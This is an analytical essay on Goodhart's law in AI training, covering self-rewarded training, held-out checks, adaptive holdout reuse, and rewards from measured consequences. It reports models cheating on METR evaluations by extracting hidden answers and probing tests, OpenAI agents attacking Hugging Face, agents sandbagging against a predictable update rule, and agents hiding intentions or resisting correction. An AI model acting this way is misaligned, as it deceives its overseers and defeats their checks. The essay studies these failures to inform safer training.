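When developers label the policy's latest outputs, they mostly label outputs that the old reward model scored highly. Retraining on these labels corrects some of the largest overestimates, which should thin the upper tail of the reward model's errors in the region the policy has reached. A KL penalty may then work better.

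A novelty bonus can change in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent has learned to predict all but one of 1,000 equally common places, and the exception is in front of a television. The bonus is 3.9 there and zero everywhere else, which puts the television's bonus more than 30 standard deviations above the average. Early in training, when every place was surprising, it hardly stood out. The bonus has an upper limit, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a few extreme values now determine what the agent seeks out.

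Independence is also hard to maintain when the model computes its own reward. A majority-vote reward lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their sense. Training on majority votes still collapsed because the reward's errors follow the model's own preferences, so the policy can make an ordinary error on every problem without needing an enormous one. Bounding a reward can also introduce new errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent with a capped reward would ignore huge losses.

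El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings may produce heavy tails. They simulated recommendation algorithms whose designers underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across all the algorithms. But the algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while another algorithm's true satisfaction was 56,539. They do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence, but it shows how a proxy can correlate well with the true goal across all the options and still fail badly for the one selected.

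### Correlates such as answer length

A reward model can learn to reward something that accompanies quality without causing it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its score by adding words that contain no information.

More data of the same kind does not correct this. Suppose readers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A thousand comparisons measure that figure to within about 3 percentage points, and a hundred thousand to within 0.3, but both teach the reward model that longer answers are better. Developers need to vary length independently of quality, for example by padding a random half of the answers with empty sentences. If readers prefer the padded version of the same answer only 45% of the time, the reward model can learn that they don't value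 the extra words. Fan and Yoon tested graders in a similar way, using edited answers.

Retraining on the policy's own outputs sometimes provides this variation by accident, because a policy that pads its answers makes them longer without improving their content. This works only while some answers remain unpadded. Developers who suspect a particular correlate can test it earlier and with less effort by editing answers themselves.

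When a model is trained on its own confidence or the agreement among its answers, its outputs alone cannot show whether that measure still tracks correctness. Training raises confidence directly, and measuring confidence again cannot reveal that its link with correctness has weakened. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting by a measure from intervening on what produces it. Picking the most common of 32 answers from an unchanged model is selection, and it leaves agreement's link with correctness intact. Training on that answer is intervention, because it changes the process that produces the next 32.

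The same problem affects questions that a model writes for itself. A solver's answers can split evenly because a question is ambiguous or because it is hard. Measuring the split on more questions doesn't distinguish these cases, but rewriting a question to remove a possible ambiguity and asking it again would.

### Gaming a predictable update rule

Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversarial agent can exploit a proxy through any of the other three kinds of failure. Correcting the proxy in a region it overrates therefore also leaves an adversary with one less error to exploit. But if the update rule is predictable, an agent can plan around that too.

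Economists call one version of this the *ratchet effect*. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its planned output got a higher target for later years, which gave its manager a reason to produce less. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled how a manager weighs the reward for producing more now against tougher targets over many later periods.

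A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a factory earns a bonus equal to its output minus its target, and after each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the actual output. One extra unit this year adds 1 to the bonus. It also raises next year's target by λ, and this increase then fades by the same fraction each year. If the manager values next year's bonus at γ times this year's, the net benefit of the extra unit is

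(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ).

With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the net benefit is 0.18. Under a fixed target it would be 1, so adapting the target removes more than four fifths of the incentive to produce. With γ = 0.99, the net benefit is 0.02. If the manager cares only about the current year, γ is 0 and the ratchet effect disappears.

A learner rewarded for improving on its own recent success rate could face the same incentive, because doing well now would make later improvement harder to show. An ordinary training step resembles the manager with γ = 0, but a far-sighted learner or an outer loop that selects among runs could favour holding back.

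*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments with people in which substantial ratchet effects nearly vanished under competition. Training that compares several attempts at the same problem creates a similar kind of competition, because an attempt that holds back scores below the others and becomes less likely. This protection would disappear if every attempt held back equally. The effect is also difficult to measure. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

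None of the experiments in the seven cases tested whether a policy would deliberately underperform to influence its future reward. But current agents can investigate how their scorers work. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding the evaluation's scorer. Developers therefore cannot rely on keeping an update rule secret. Randomising it may help more, because an agent that knows a tenth of its outputs will be audited still cannot tell which ones.

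## Checks against known answers that stay outside training

Developers who train a model on its own votes or confidence can still set aside a few hundred problems with known answers. They can use these for a *held-out check*, a grounded check that they run during training but never use as a reward. Ordinary training steps therefore don't optimize the policy to pass it.

Developers can detect over-optimisation by tracking accuracy on the held-out problems alongside the self-assigned reward. Both usually rise while training is going well. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, the policy is getting better at earning reward and worse at the task. The developers should then stop, or roll back to an earlier *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model). Saving checkpoints matters because the policies that Wolf and colleagues badly over-optimised did not recover, even with a better reward.

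### A procedure with a threshold

For a model that is learning mathematics, the procedure could be:

1. Before training, draw three random sets of 400 problems with known answers from the same source as the training problems, with no overlap. Call them the watch set, the confirmation set and the final set.
2. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint and record its average self-assigned reward and its accuracy on the watch set.
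3. Compare it with the checkpoint that has done best on the watch set so far. Pause training if the self-assigned reward is higher but accuracy is lower by more than two standard errors of the difference.
4. Test both checkpoints on the confirmation set. If accuracy is lower by more than two standard errors there too, roll back. Otherwise, continue.
5. Use the final set once, to report the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint.

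The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. For n problems with one attempt each and an accuracy of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 problems and 50% accuracy, this is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If each checkpoint had its own 400 problems, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints would have a standard error of 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5 points, and only a fall of more than 7 points would trigger the alarm.

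Testing both checkpoints on the same problems usually narrows this error, because problems that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 8% of the problems go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 4 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/400) ≈ 0.017.

The threshold is now about 3.4 points, so the alarm goes off.

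More attempts per problem help too. Suppose a model solves half of the 400 problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If it takes the test twice with one attempt per problem, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. With 32 attempts per problem, this drops to 0.5 points. But the extra attempts don't make the problems more representative.

The confirmation set is meant to filter out the false alarms that frequent testing produces. If two checkpoints are equally good, the later one will score more than two standard errors lower about 2.3% of the time. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Comparing with the best earlier checkpoint raises that chance, because its score was probably lucky. That luck doesn't carry over to new problems, so only about one false alarm in 40 should reappear on the confirmation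 set.

A check of this size will catch a collapse quickly but a slow decline only late. If accuracy falls by half a point between checks, the decline takes about seven checks to cross the threshold.

### What held-out checks showed in practice

Shafayat and colleagues tested early stopping on the DAPO problems, where training on majority votes had collapsed. They held out 1% of them, about 170 problems, and stopped where accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on every other test set peaked at nearly the same step and was close to its best when they stopped, so any of the sets could have served as the check. All of them were competition mathematics, though, so the result doesn't show that a mathematics check would protect other skills. Early stopping also preserves only the gains already made, which in this run were smaller than those from training with known answers.

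He and colleagues tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of attempts whose self-assigned reward equals the reward the known answer would have given. Suppose the right answer is 5, and eight attempts give 7, 7, 7, 7, 5, 2, 3 and 9. The majority vote picks 7, so it wrongly rewards the four 7s and wrongly gives the 5 nothing. The other three attempts correctly get nothing, so reward accuracy is 3/8. During training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while both reward accuracy and accuracy on three separate contest sets fell.

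Reward accuracy alone would be a poor trigger for stopping, because it can fall while the model improves. When He and colleagues trained models to check their own solutions to number puzzles, reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit the checker, then recovered, while the true reward rose throughout. In their run on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, accuracy on other problems also improved. The trigger should therefore be based on the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set.

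### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also compare models by when they collapse. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when a model trains on its own majority answers. A late collapse suggests that the model's confidence matches correctness fairly well. They propose the measure as a quick way to predict how much a base model would gain from ordinary training with known answers.

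The method was tested on seven models from three families. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from one pass of training with known answers, as measured on a 2024 mathematics contest. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate over 256 attempts with its success rate on one. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the method used an estimated 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with known answers. But seven models is a small sample. Under those settings, three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four took between 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between a weak group and a strong one.

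The method needs no known answers for training, because the votes supply the reward, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% does require them. Known answers to a sample of 100 training problems would be enough to see reward accuracy fall from 50% to almost nothing. In a field with no known answers, a team could only watch the majority-vote reward approach its maximum. That would not be enough to identify a collapse, because the same thing happened in the stable run on 32 ordinary problems, where the model settled on its answers without collapsing.

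Reward accuracy also falls below the 1% threshold far too late to save a run. When the majority answer is wrong, the only correct rewards are the zeros for attempts that give a different wrong answer. Reward accuracy can therefore fall below 1% only when, on nearly every problem, nearly all attempts give the same wrong answer.

### Alarms that need no answers

Some warning signs require no known answers. For example, KL divergence jumped with the collapse on DAPO. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the problems, accuracy held and KL divergence stayed far lower, only slightly above its level in training with known answers. The self-assigned reward was less informative, because it quickly reached about 0.9 on the easy problems without any collapse.

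A KL threshold is hard to choose in advance because useful learning also moves the policy. When He and colleagues varied the number of training problems, the KL divergence was only about twice as high at a size where training collapsed as at a stable one, which is too small a gap to give a threshold for other models. Researchers also measure KL divergence differently. Shafayat and colleagues averaged it over tokens, while Gao and colleagues measured it over whole answers. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

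The entropy of the model's outputs is even harder to interpret. In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster under majority voting than under training with known answers. But the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues had very high entropy because it wrote nearly random text before its final answer, so an alarm for low entropy would have missed that collapse.

Developers could also track how often the most common final answer appears across different problems. If the share of problems answered "1" rises from 3% to 40%, something has almost certainly gone wrong. This alarm would have missed the failure of Ding's network, which kept its answers balanced. Alarms like these are most useful for deciding when to run the held-out check, since they take almost no compute to run at every step.

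### How a check wears out

The policy gets no reward for its held-out score, but developers act on that score, and each decision can fit the run a little more closely to the held-out problems. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy on average. With 400 problems, that is nearly 5 percentage points, and with 100 checkpoints instead of 20, it would be about 6.

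Checkpoints from one run share many of their errors, which reduces the inflation. If half the error variance is common to all of them, the best of 20 scores only about 3.3 points too high. When all the checkpoints are equally good, picking the highest-scoring one does no harm as long as nobody treats its score as accurate. The final set in the procedure gives an unbiased figure because it isn't used to choose the checkpoint.

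The risk is greater with an automated trainer that rolls back, changes a setting and retries until the held-out score improves. This is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. It selects for the held-out score, so the check becomes another proxy, though a weakly optimised one.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how far repeated use of a held-out set can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. They picked 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They list checking when to stop training as a common way of reusing a held-out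 set.

### Revealing less about the held-out problems

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. For each model the analyst submits, it compares training accuracy with held-out accuracy. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

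Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true accuracy until the analyst has overfitted as many times as the budget allows. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. But the theorem's constants are large, so its formula requires about 5.5 million held-out examples for 100 questions, a maximum error of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. If the team fixed all 100 models in advance, about 1,700 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's parameter values for direct use, and looser ones prevented overfitting in their experiment with 10,000 examples.

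A check that only raises an alarm can reveal even less. In a second method, SparseValidate, the analyst asks only yes-or-no questions, and the budget limits how many times the answer can be yes. If a program compares the checkpoints and gives the trainer no information until the first alarm, the trainer cannot adapt to the held-out problems before then. With 20 checkpoints, 400 problems and one attempt per problem, the chance that any score is more than 10 points too high is at most 20 × e^(−8), or about 0.7%. A small held-out set is therefore much more reliable if the people adjusting the run don't see its scores.

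*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and rounding to the nearest 5, it would report held-out scores of 50%, 53%, 58%, 56% and 41% as 50%, 50%, 60%, 60% and 60%.

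The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and its error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The Ladder can therefore help a team choose a checkpoint, but it cannot show a decline such as the fall to 41% in the example. A team could stop after, say, ten checks without improvement, but that would also end runs that had only levelled off.

The formal bound also requires many problems here, about 33,000 to guarantee an error of at most 10 points over 20 checkpoints with 95% confidence and a 5-point margin. Normal use may do less damage than the worst case. When Blum and Hardt analysed submissions to a real competition, the ordinary leaderboard's errors were mostly no larger than chance would produce. But under a deliberate attack, its accuracy fell rapidly, while the Ladder's scores stayed only slightly biased.

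An adaptive trainer can break the assumptions behind both guarantees:

- **Random draws from a fixed source.** A model that writes its own problems keeps changing what it trains on. The held-out score can remain accurate for the original problems while becoming less relevant to the new ones.
- **No other access to the held-out set.** A model that searches the web may find the problems there. Test-time training uses the test questions themselves, so the score may no longer predict accuracy on new questions, even if the answers stay hidden.
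- **One participant.** *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses entrants with several accounts and finds that the number of examples sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Fifty training runs that share one held-out set are in a similar position.
- **A usable first estimate.** Thresholdout normally starts from training accuracy, which a team without known answers to its training problems cannot compute. The theorem allows any other estimate, but the self-assigned reward would move away from true accuracy during a collapse, and every check would then use up some of the budget.

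### What known answers cannot catch

Many tasks have no known answers. A program can check the result of a calculation, but not whether an essay is fair or a research plan is promising. Developers can monitor performance on such tasks with a panel of judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for medical answers, but a policy may learn to mislead the judges.

A check can also be accurate but cover the wrong problems. If a model trains on mathematics and code, its scores on held-out mathematics problems may rise steadily while its programs get worse. Developers can add a separate held-out set for each skill they care about, but watching more sets will produce more false alarms.

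A capable model may also cheat on the check. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

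| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to score an attempt that passes the tests by cheating. METR's standard method also depends on detecting the cheating, which requires the judgement that the check was supposed to avoid.

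Undetected cheating could also keep a tripwire from going off. Suppose a model's honest success rate on held-out coding problems falls from 50% to 40%, while the share it passes by cheating rises from 2% to 15%. Its held-out score still rises from 52% to 55%, along with its self-assigned reward. Developers can make this less likely by keeping answers and tests where the model cannot reach them, and by reading a sample of passing attempts.

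METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

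## What this means for alignment when outside checks are scarce

Held-out checks work well for mathematics because people can establish the answers before training starts. Nobody can write that kind of answer key for honesty, harmlessness or good judgement, so developers have far fewer grounded checks on a model's values.

Developers do have some outside checks. For example, if a model reports that all its tests passed on a computer where the testing software is missing, the computer's log shows that the report is false. But no log shows whether a model gave its real reason for recommending a medical treatment. The recommendation itself is also hard to check, because harm can take years to appear and careful people disagree about what good judgement requires.

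A model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that future models need to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it would hold those values when it believes it is unsupervised.

According to Pachocki, developers now use two main methods to train values. The first rewards a model for following a written specification or constitution, usually with another AI as the grader. It works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. The second relies on examples of good behavior in the text the model first learned from. Later training on very hard goals can undermine this method by teaching the model to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves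 the goal.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that trained values can carry over unevenly to new situations. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's agents kept to one limit, not manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose getting more outside information from the world. They criticize human feedback because experts usually judge an agent's action before anyone sees its results. Someone who has eaten a cake knows more about the recipe than an expert who has only read it. Experts also can't reward a good strategy they fail to appreciate, which limits how far an agent can surpass them.

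They would instead reward agents for measured results, such as a student's exam marks, a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. No single measurement captures what a user wants, so their design has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measurements. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the combination to increase that satisfaction.

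Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network for combining the measurements, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is a measurement and each w is its weight. Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward is the number of steps per day in thousands plus w times the hours of sleep. One plan leads to 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, and another leads to 9,000 steps and 8 hours. With w = 0, the first plan wins by 14 to 9. The user tries it, feels exhausted and complains, so the system raises w to 2. The second plan now wins by 25 to 24.

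A single complaint can therefore redirect a lot of later learning. Silver and Sutton argue that this lets people correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were maximising paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games a target. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

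The proposal has an advantage over rewards based on a model's confidence or votes, because both levels bring in outside information. Advice that sounds good but doesn't work won't improve the user's fitness, even if it pleases an expert who reads it.

But the user's feedback carries little information. One "good" or "bad" rating a day provides at most one bit. Choosing each of 100 weights from 16 possible values takes 400 bits, or more than a year of ratings, if the system starts with no estimate of what people want. A language model starts with a fairly good estimate and would need much less feedback, but most of the reward would then come from that estimate. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that Silver and Sutton also don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict.

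### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025), in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents will come to learn mainly from experience, but expects this reward design to make them dangerous. He argues that even with 100 adjustable weights, a capable enough agent would behave badly under every setting. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise. If every available reward is bad, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. Making user satisfaction the overall goal doesn't solve this either, because the agent could pressure or change the user, as with the influenceable rewards discussed earlier.

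Byrnes also doubts that people will be able to keep correcting the reward. When an agent misbehaves now, developers change its reward or its environment and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent drove in circles collecting points while its boat was on fire, and developers could respond by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But an agent that plans well enough will plan ways to avoid correction. It may hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. The user's feedback would then stay positive, and the weights would stop changing even though the agent's goals were still wrong.

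Correction can also come too late even when the reward is right. The agents Byrnes has in mind choose plans with a value function learned from past rewards. If a new plan turns out badly, the reward lowers its estimated value for next time, but that doesn't help if the plan was to edit the reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because their present values reject it, even though they would find it rewarding. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks a drug's effects. An agent might similarly protect its present goals from its own reward.

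His claim that every setting of the weights is dangerous is harder to accept. He supports it with examples, and whether it holds depends on how powerful the agent is. A fitness assistant that can only send messages could be useful under many different weights. Silver and Sutton could reply that users will have corrected the worst weights by the time agents become more powerful. The disagreement then depends on whether people finish correcting the reward before the agent can stop them. The two-level design doesn't ensure that they will, and the paperclip example assumes it.

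One possible safeguard is to reward only short-term results. An agent that has to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seek control over them. But it also couldn't plan months ahead, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from such agents. Byrnes agrees with them that long-term goals are probably necessary for human-level AI. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some very capable people have good values, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to write it.

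One commenter on his post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, which would provide tools for alignment too. Another expected fixes to work in every case that developers test and then fail in a more extreme one. Both views could be right, because developers have a strong commercial reason to fix exploits that make a product worse but a much weaker one to look for exploits that don't visibly affect performance.

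Byrnes was optimistic about the language models of the time. He expected companies to correct the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, very soon and without new ideas. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that ordinary debugging has been less effective than he expected. Debugging does seem to help, since Pachocki reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Byrnes was optimistic because language models get most of their behaviour from human writing, and an agent that learned almost everything from rewards would not have that starting point.

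### Can preferences about preferences end the regress?

The claim that adaptive and intrinsic objectives only move Goodhart's law to a new proxy seems to lead to an infinite regress when applied to values. The user's feedback corrects the reward, but the feedback can be wrong too, so something else has to correct it. The regress appears to end only at a true value function, which nobody can write down.

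One response is that no such function exists or needs to. People have many preferences, often vague and conflicting. They also have *meta-preferences* about how others should interpret them and which of their preferences should win in a conflict. A system can fail people by violating these, even if no one has defined their true values.

Take Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories until a recommender system changed his mind. It's hard to say whether his earlier or later tastes are his true values. But both before and after the change, he may object to a machine changing people's views to increase its own score. If he does, that is enough to rule out the system's policy.

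Meta-preferences also help explain why predicting approval is not enough. A system trained to predict when people will click "like" gets the same training signal whether or not they are right to click it. Covering a camera with a pleasant picture could work as well as improving the scene in front of it. A system that models people as having desires and sometimes mistaken beliefs can at least represent the difference between a good result and one that people mistakenly call good.

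This removes the need for a single true value function, but the system still has to learn people's meta-preferences from data, and its estimate of them is another proxy. Meta-preferences can also be vague and contradictory. And if the recommender persuades Bob that he likes having his mind changed, his objection disappears too.

Developers can reduce the risk by optimising an uncertain estimate less strongly. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary plans instead of always taking the top one. If one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. But if its choices become the new pool and it picks from the top 1% of those, the risk can rise to one in 100. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times, so a small risk at each step does not guarantee a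 small risk at the end.

### What AI companies have measured

Most of the evidence about how much people still check comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so that companies need to provide direct evidence. In September, Anthropic published figures on its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives these:

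| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August, less than 1% in February |
| Work in which AI collaborates with people or leads | more than 90% |
| Work done with full autonomy | none of the work measured |
| Agent decisions blocked by automatic monitoring | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for further automated review | about 100,000 a week |
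| Cases passed on to people | about 50 a week |
| Research computing power used for safety | about 6%, or 12% for AI-driven research |

"Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the safety figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

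Anthropic notes that its own models rated how much of the work Claude leads, so the figure is not a grounded check. Asking staff may not be much better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, says it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same measure with their own data and have a third party validate it.

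These figures describe who does the work and how much of it people review, but not how much of the training reward comes from AI judgements. They do show that human attention is scarce, since people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Those are the ones the automated system ranks highest, so reading them reveals little about what it ranks too low. If people also read 50 random transcripts from the other 99,950 and found no problems, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share with problems would still be 5.8%, or about 5,800 transcripts a week.

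OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the results of this reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. The reasoning then works much like a held-out check, though not a grounded one, because the model writes it. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026, covered in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend withholding this reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

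Keeping that separation has proved difficult. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

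Pachocki says that even without such accidents, OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

OpenAI's most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), states that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and believes that frontier models should train without live internet access. This makes Silver and Sutton's proposal harder to carry out, because a contained model can't learn from most of the real consequences of its actions.

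Pachocki also forecasts, based partly on internal results, that AI could soon drive much of its own improvement. The measurements show that AI does more of the work and that people directly review only a small part of it, but they do not show that models' values have become worse as a result.

### Auditing, training or restricting self-reward

Suppose a team can obtain at most 1,000 careful expert judgements of a model's honesty. It could keep them for audits, train on them, or avoid self-rewarded training wherever such judgements would be needed.

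A team can usually spare some judgements from training and use them for audits. Under Aouad and colleagues' upper bound, ignoring constants, training on 500 comparisons instead of 1,000 would lower the achievable gain by only about 5%. The team could use the other 500 judgements to estimate how often the model is dishonest, to within about 4.5 percentage points. Without that audit, it would have only the reward model's scores to rely on.

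Audits become less reliable as developers act on the results, and outsiders need to know that a company hasn't trained on the audits. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* asks for third parties to confirm that Anthropic is not training against its alignment evaluations. Anthropic's evaluator plan could help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the plan would give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of employees.

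The argument for using expert judgements in training is that an audit can find a fault but doesn't correct it. Wolf and colleagues reduced over-optimisation by giving the reward model new labels for the policy's latest answers. A team can use the same judgements for both auditing and training if it audits first. Experts judge the latest answers, and the team compares their judgements with the current reward model's scores before adding the judgements to the next reward model's training data. The comparison is fair because the current reward model wasn't trained on those judgements.

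But this teaches the policy to avoid whatever these experts notice. If they never notice a certain kind of misleading answer, neither the audit nor the training will correct it. The team therefore needs to exclude some checking methods from training, as well as some examples. For instance, it might reserve long investigations by a separate group for evaluation.

A team can also use an audit to find out when cheating began, repair the training task that rewarded it, and restart from an earlier checkpoint. No training step then rewards the model for evading the audit, but repeated restarts still select for cheating that the audit misses. Suppose half of all runs end with an honest model, 40% with visible cheating and 10% with hidden cheating, and repairs don't change these odds. If the team restarts after every visible case, 83% of the models it accepts are honest and 17% cheat in hidden ways.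 That is much better than accepting every run, but it raises the share of accepted models with hidden cheating from 10% to 17%.

The most cautious policy is to allow self-rewarded training only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where known answers or working tests can reveal a collapse. People would then have to supply the feedback on values themselves, or frequently audit an AI grader that applies a constitution. This would prevent a model from becoming the only judge of its own honesty. But Pachocki says current methods already improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and the restriction could widen that gap.

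A reliable test of whether a model succeeded also doesn't check how it succeeded. The Hugging Face attack happened during a cybersecurity evaluation with its own scorer. Even a scorer that correctly detected every successful break-in would not show whether the agent had permission to break into that computer.
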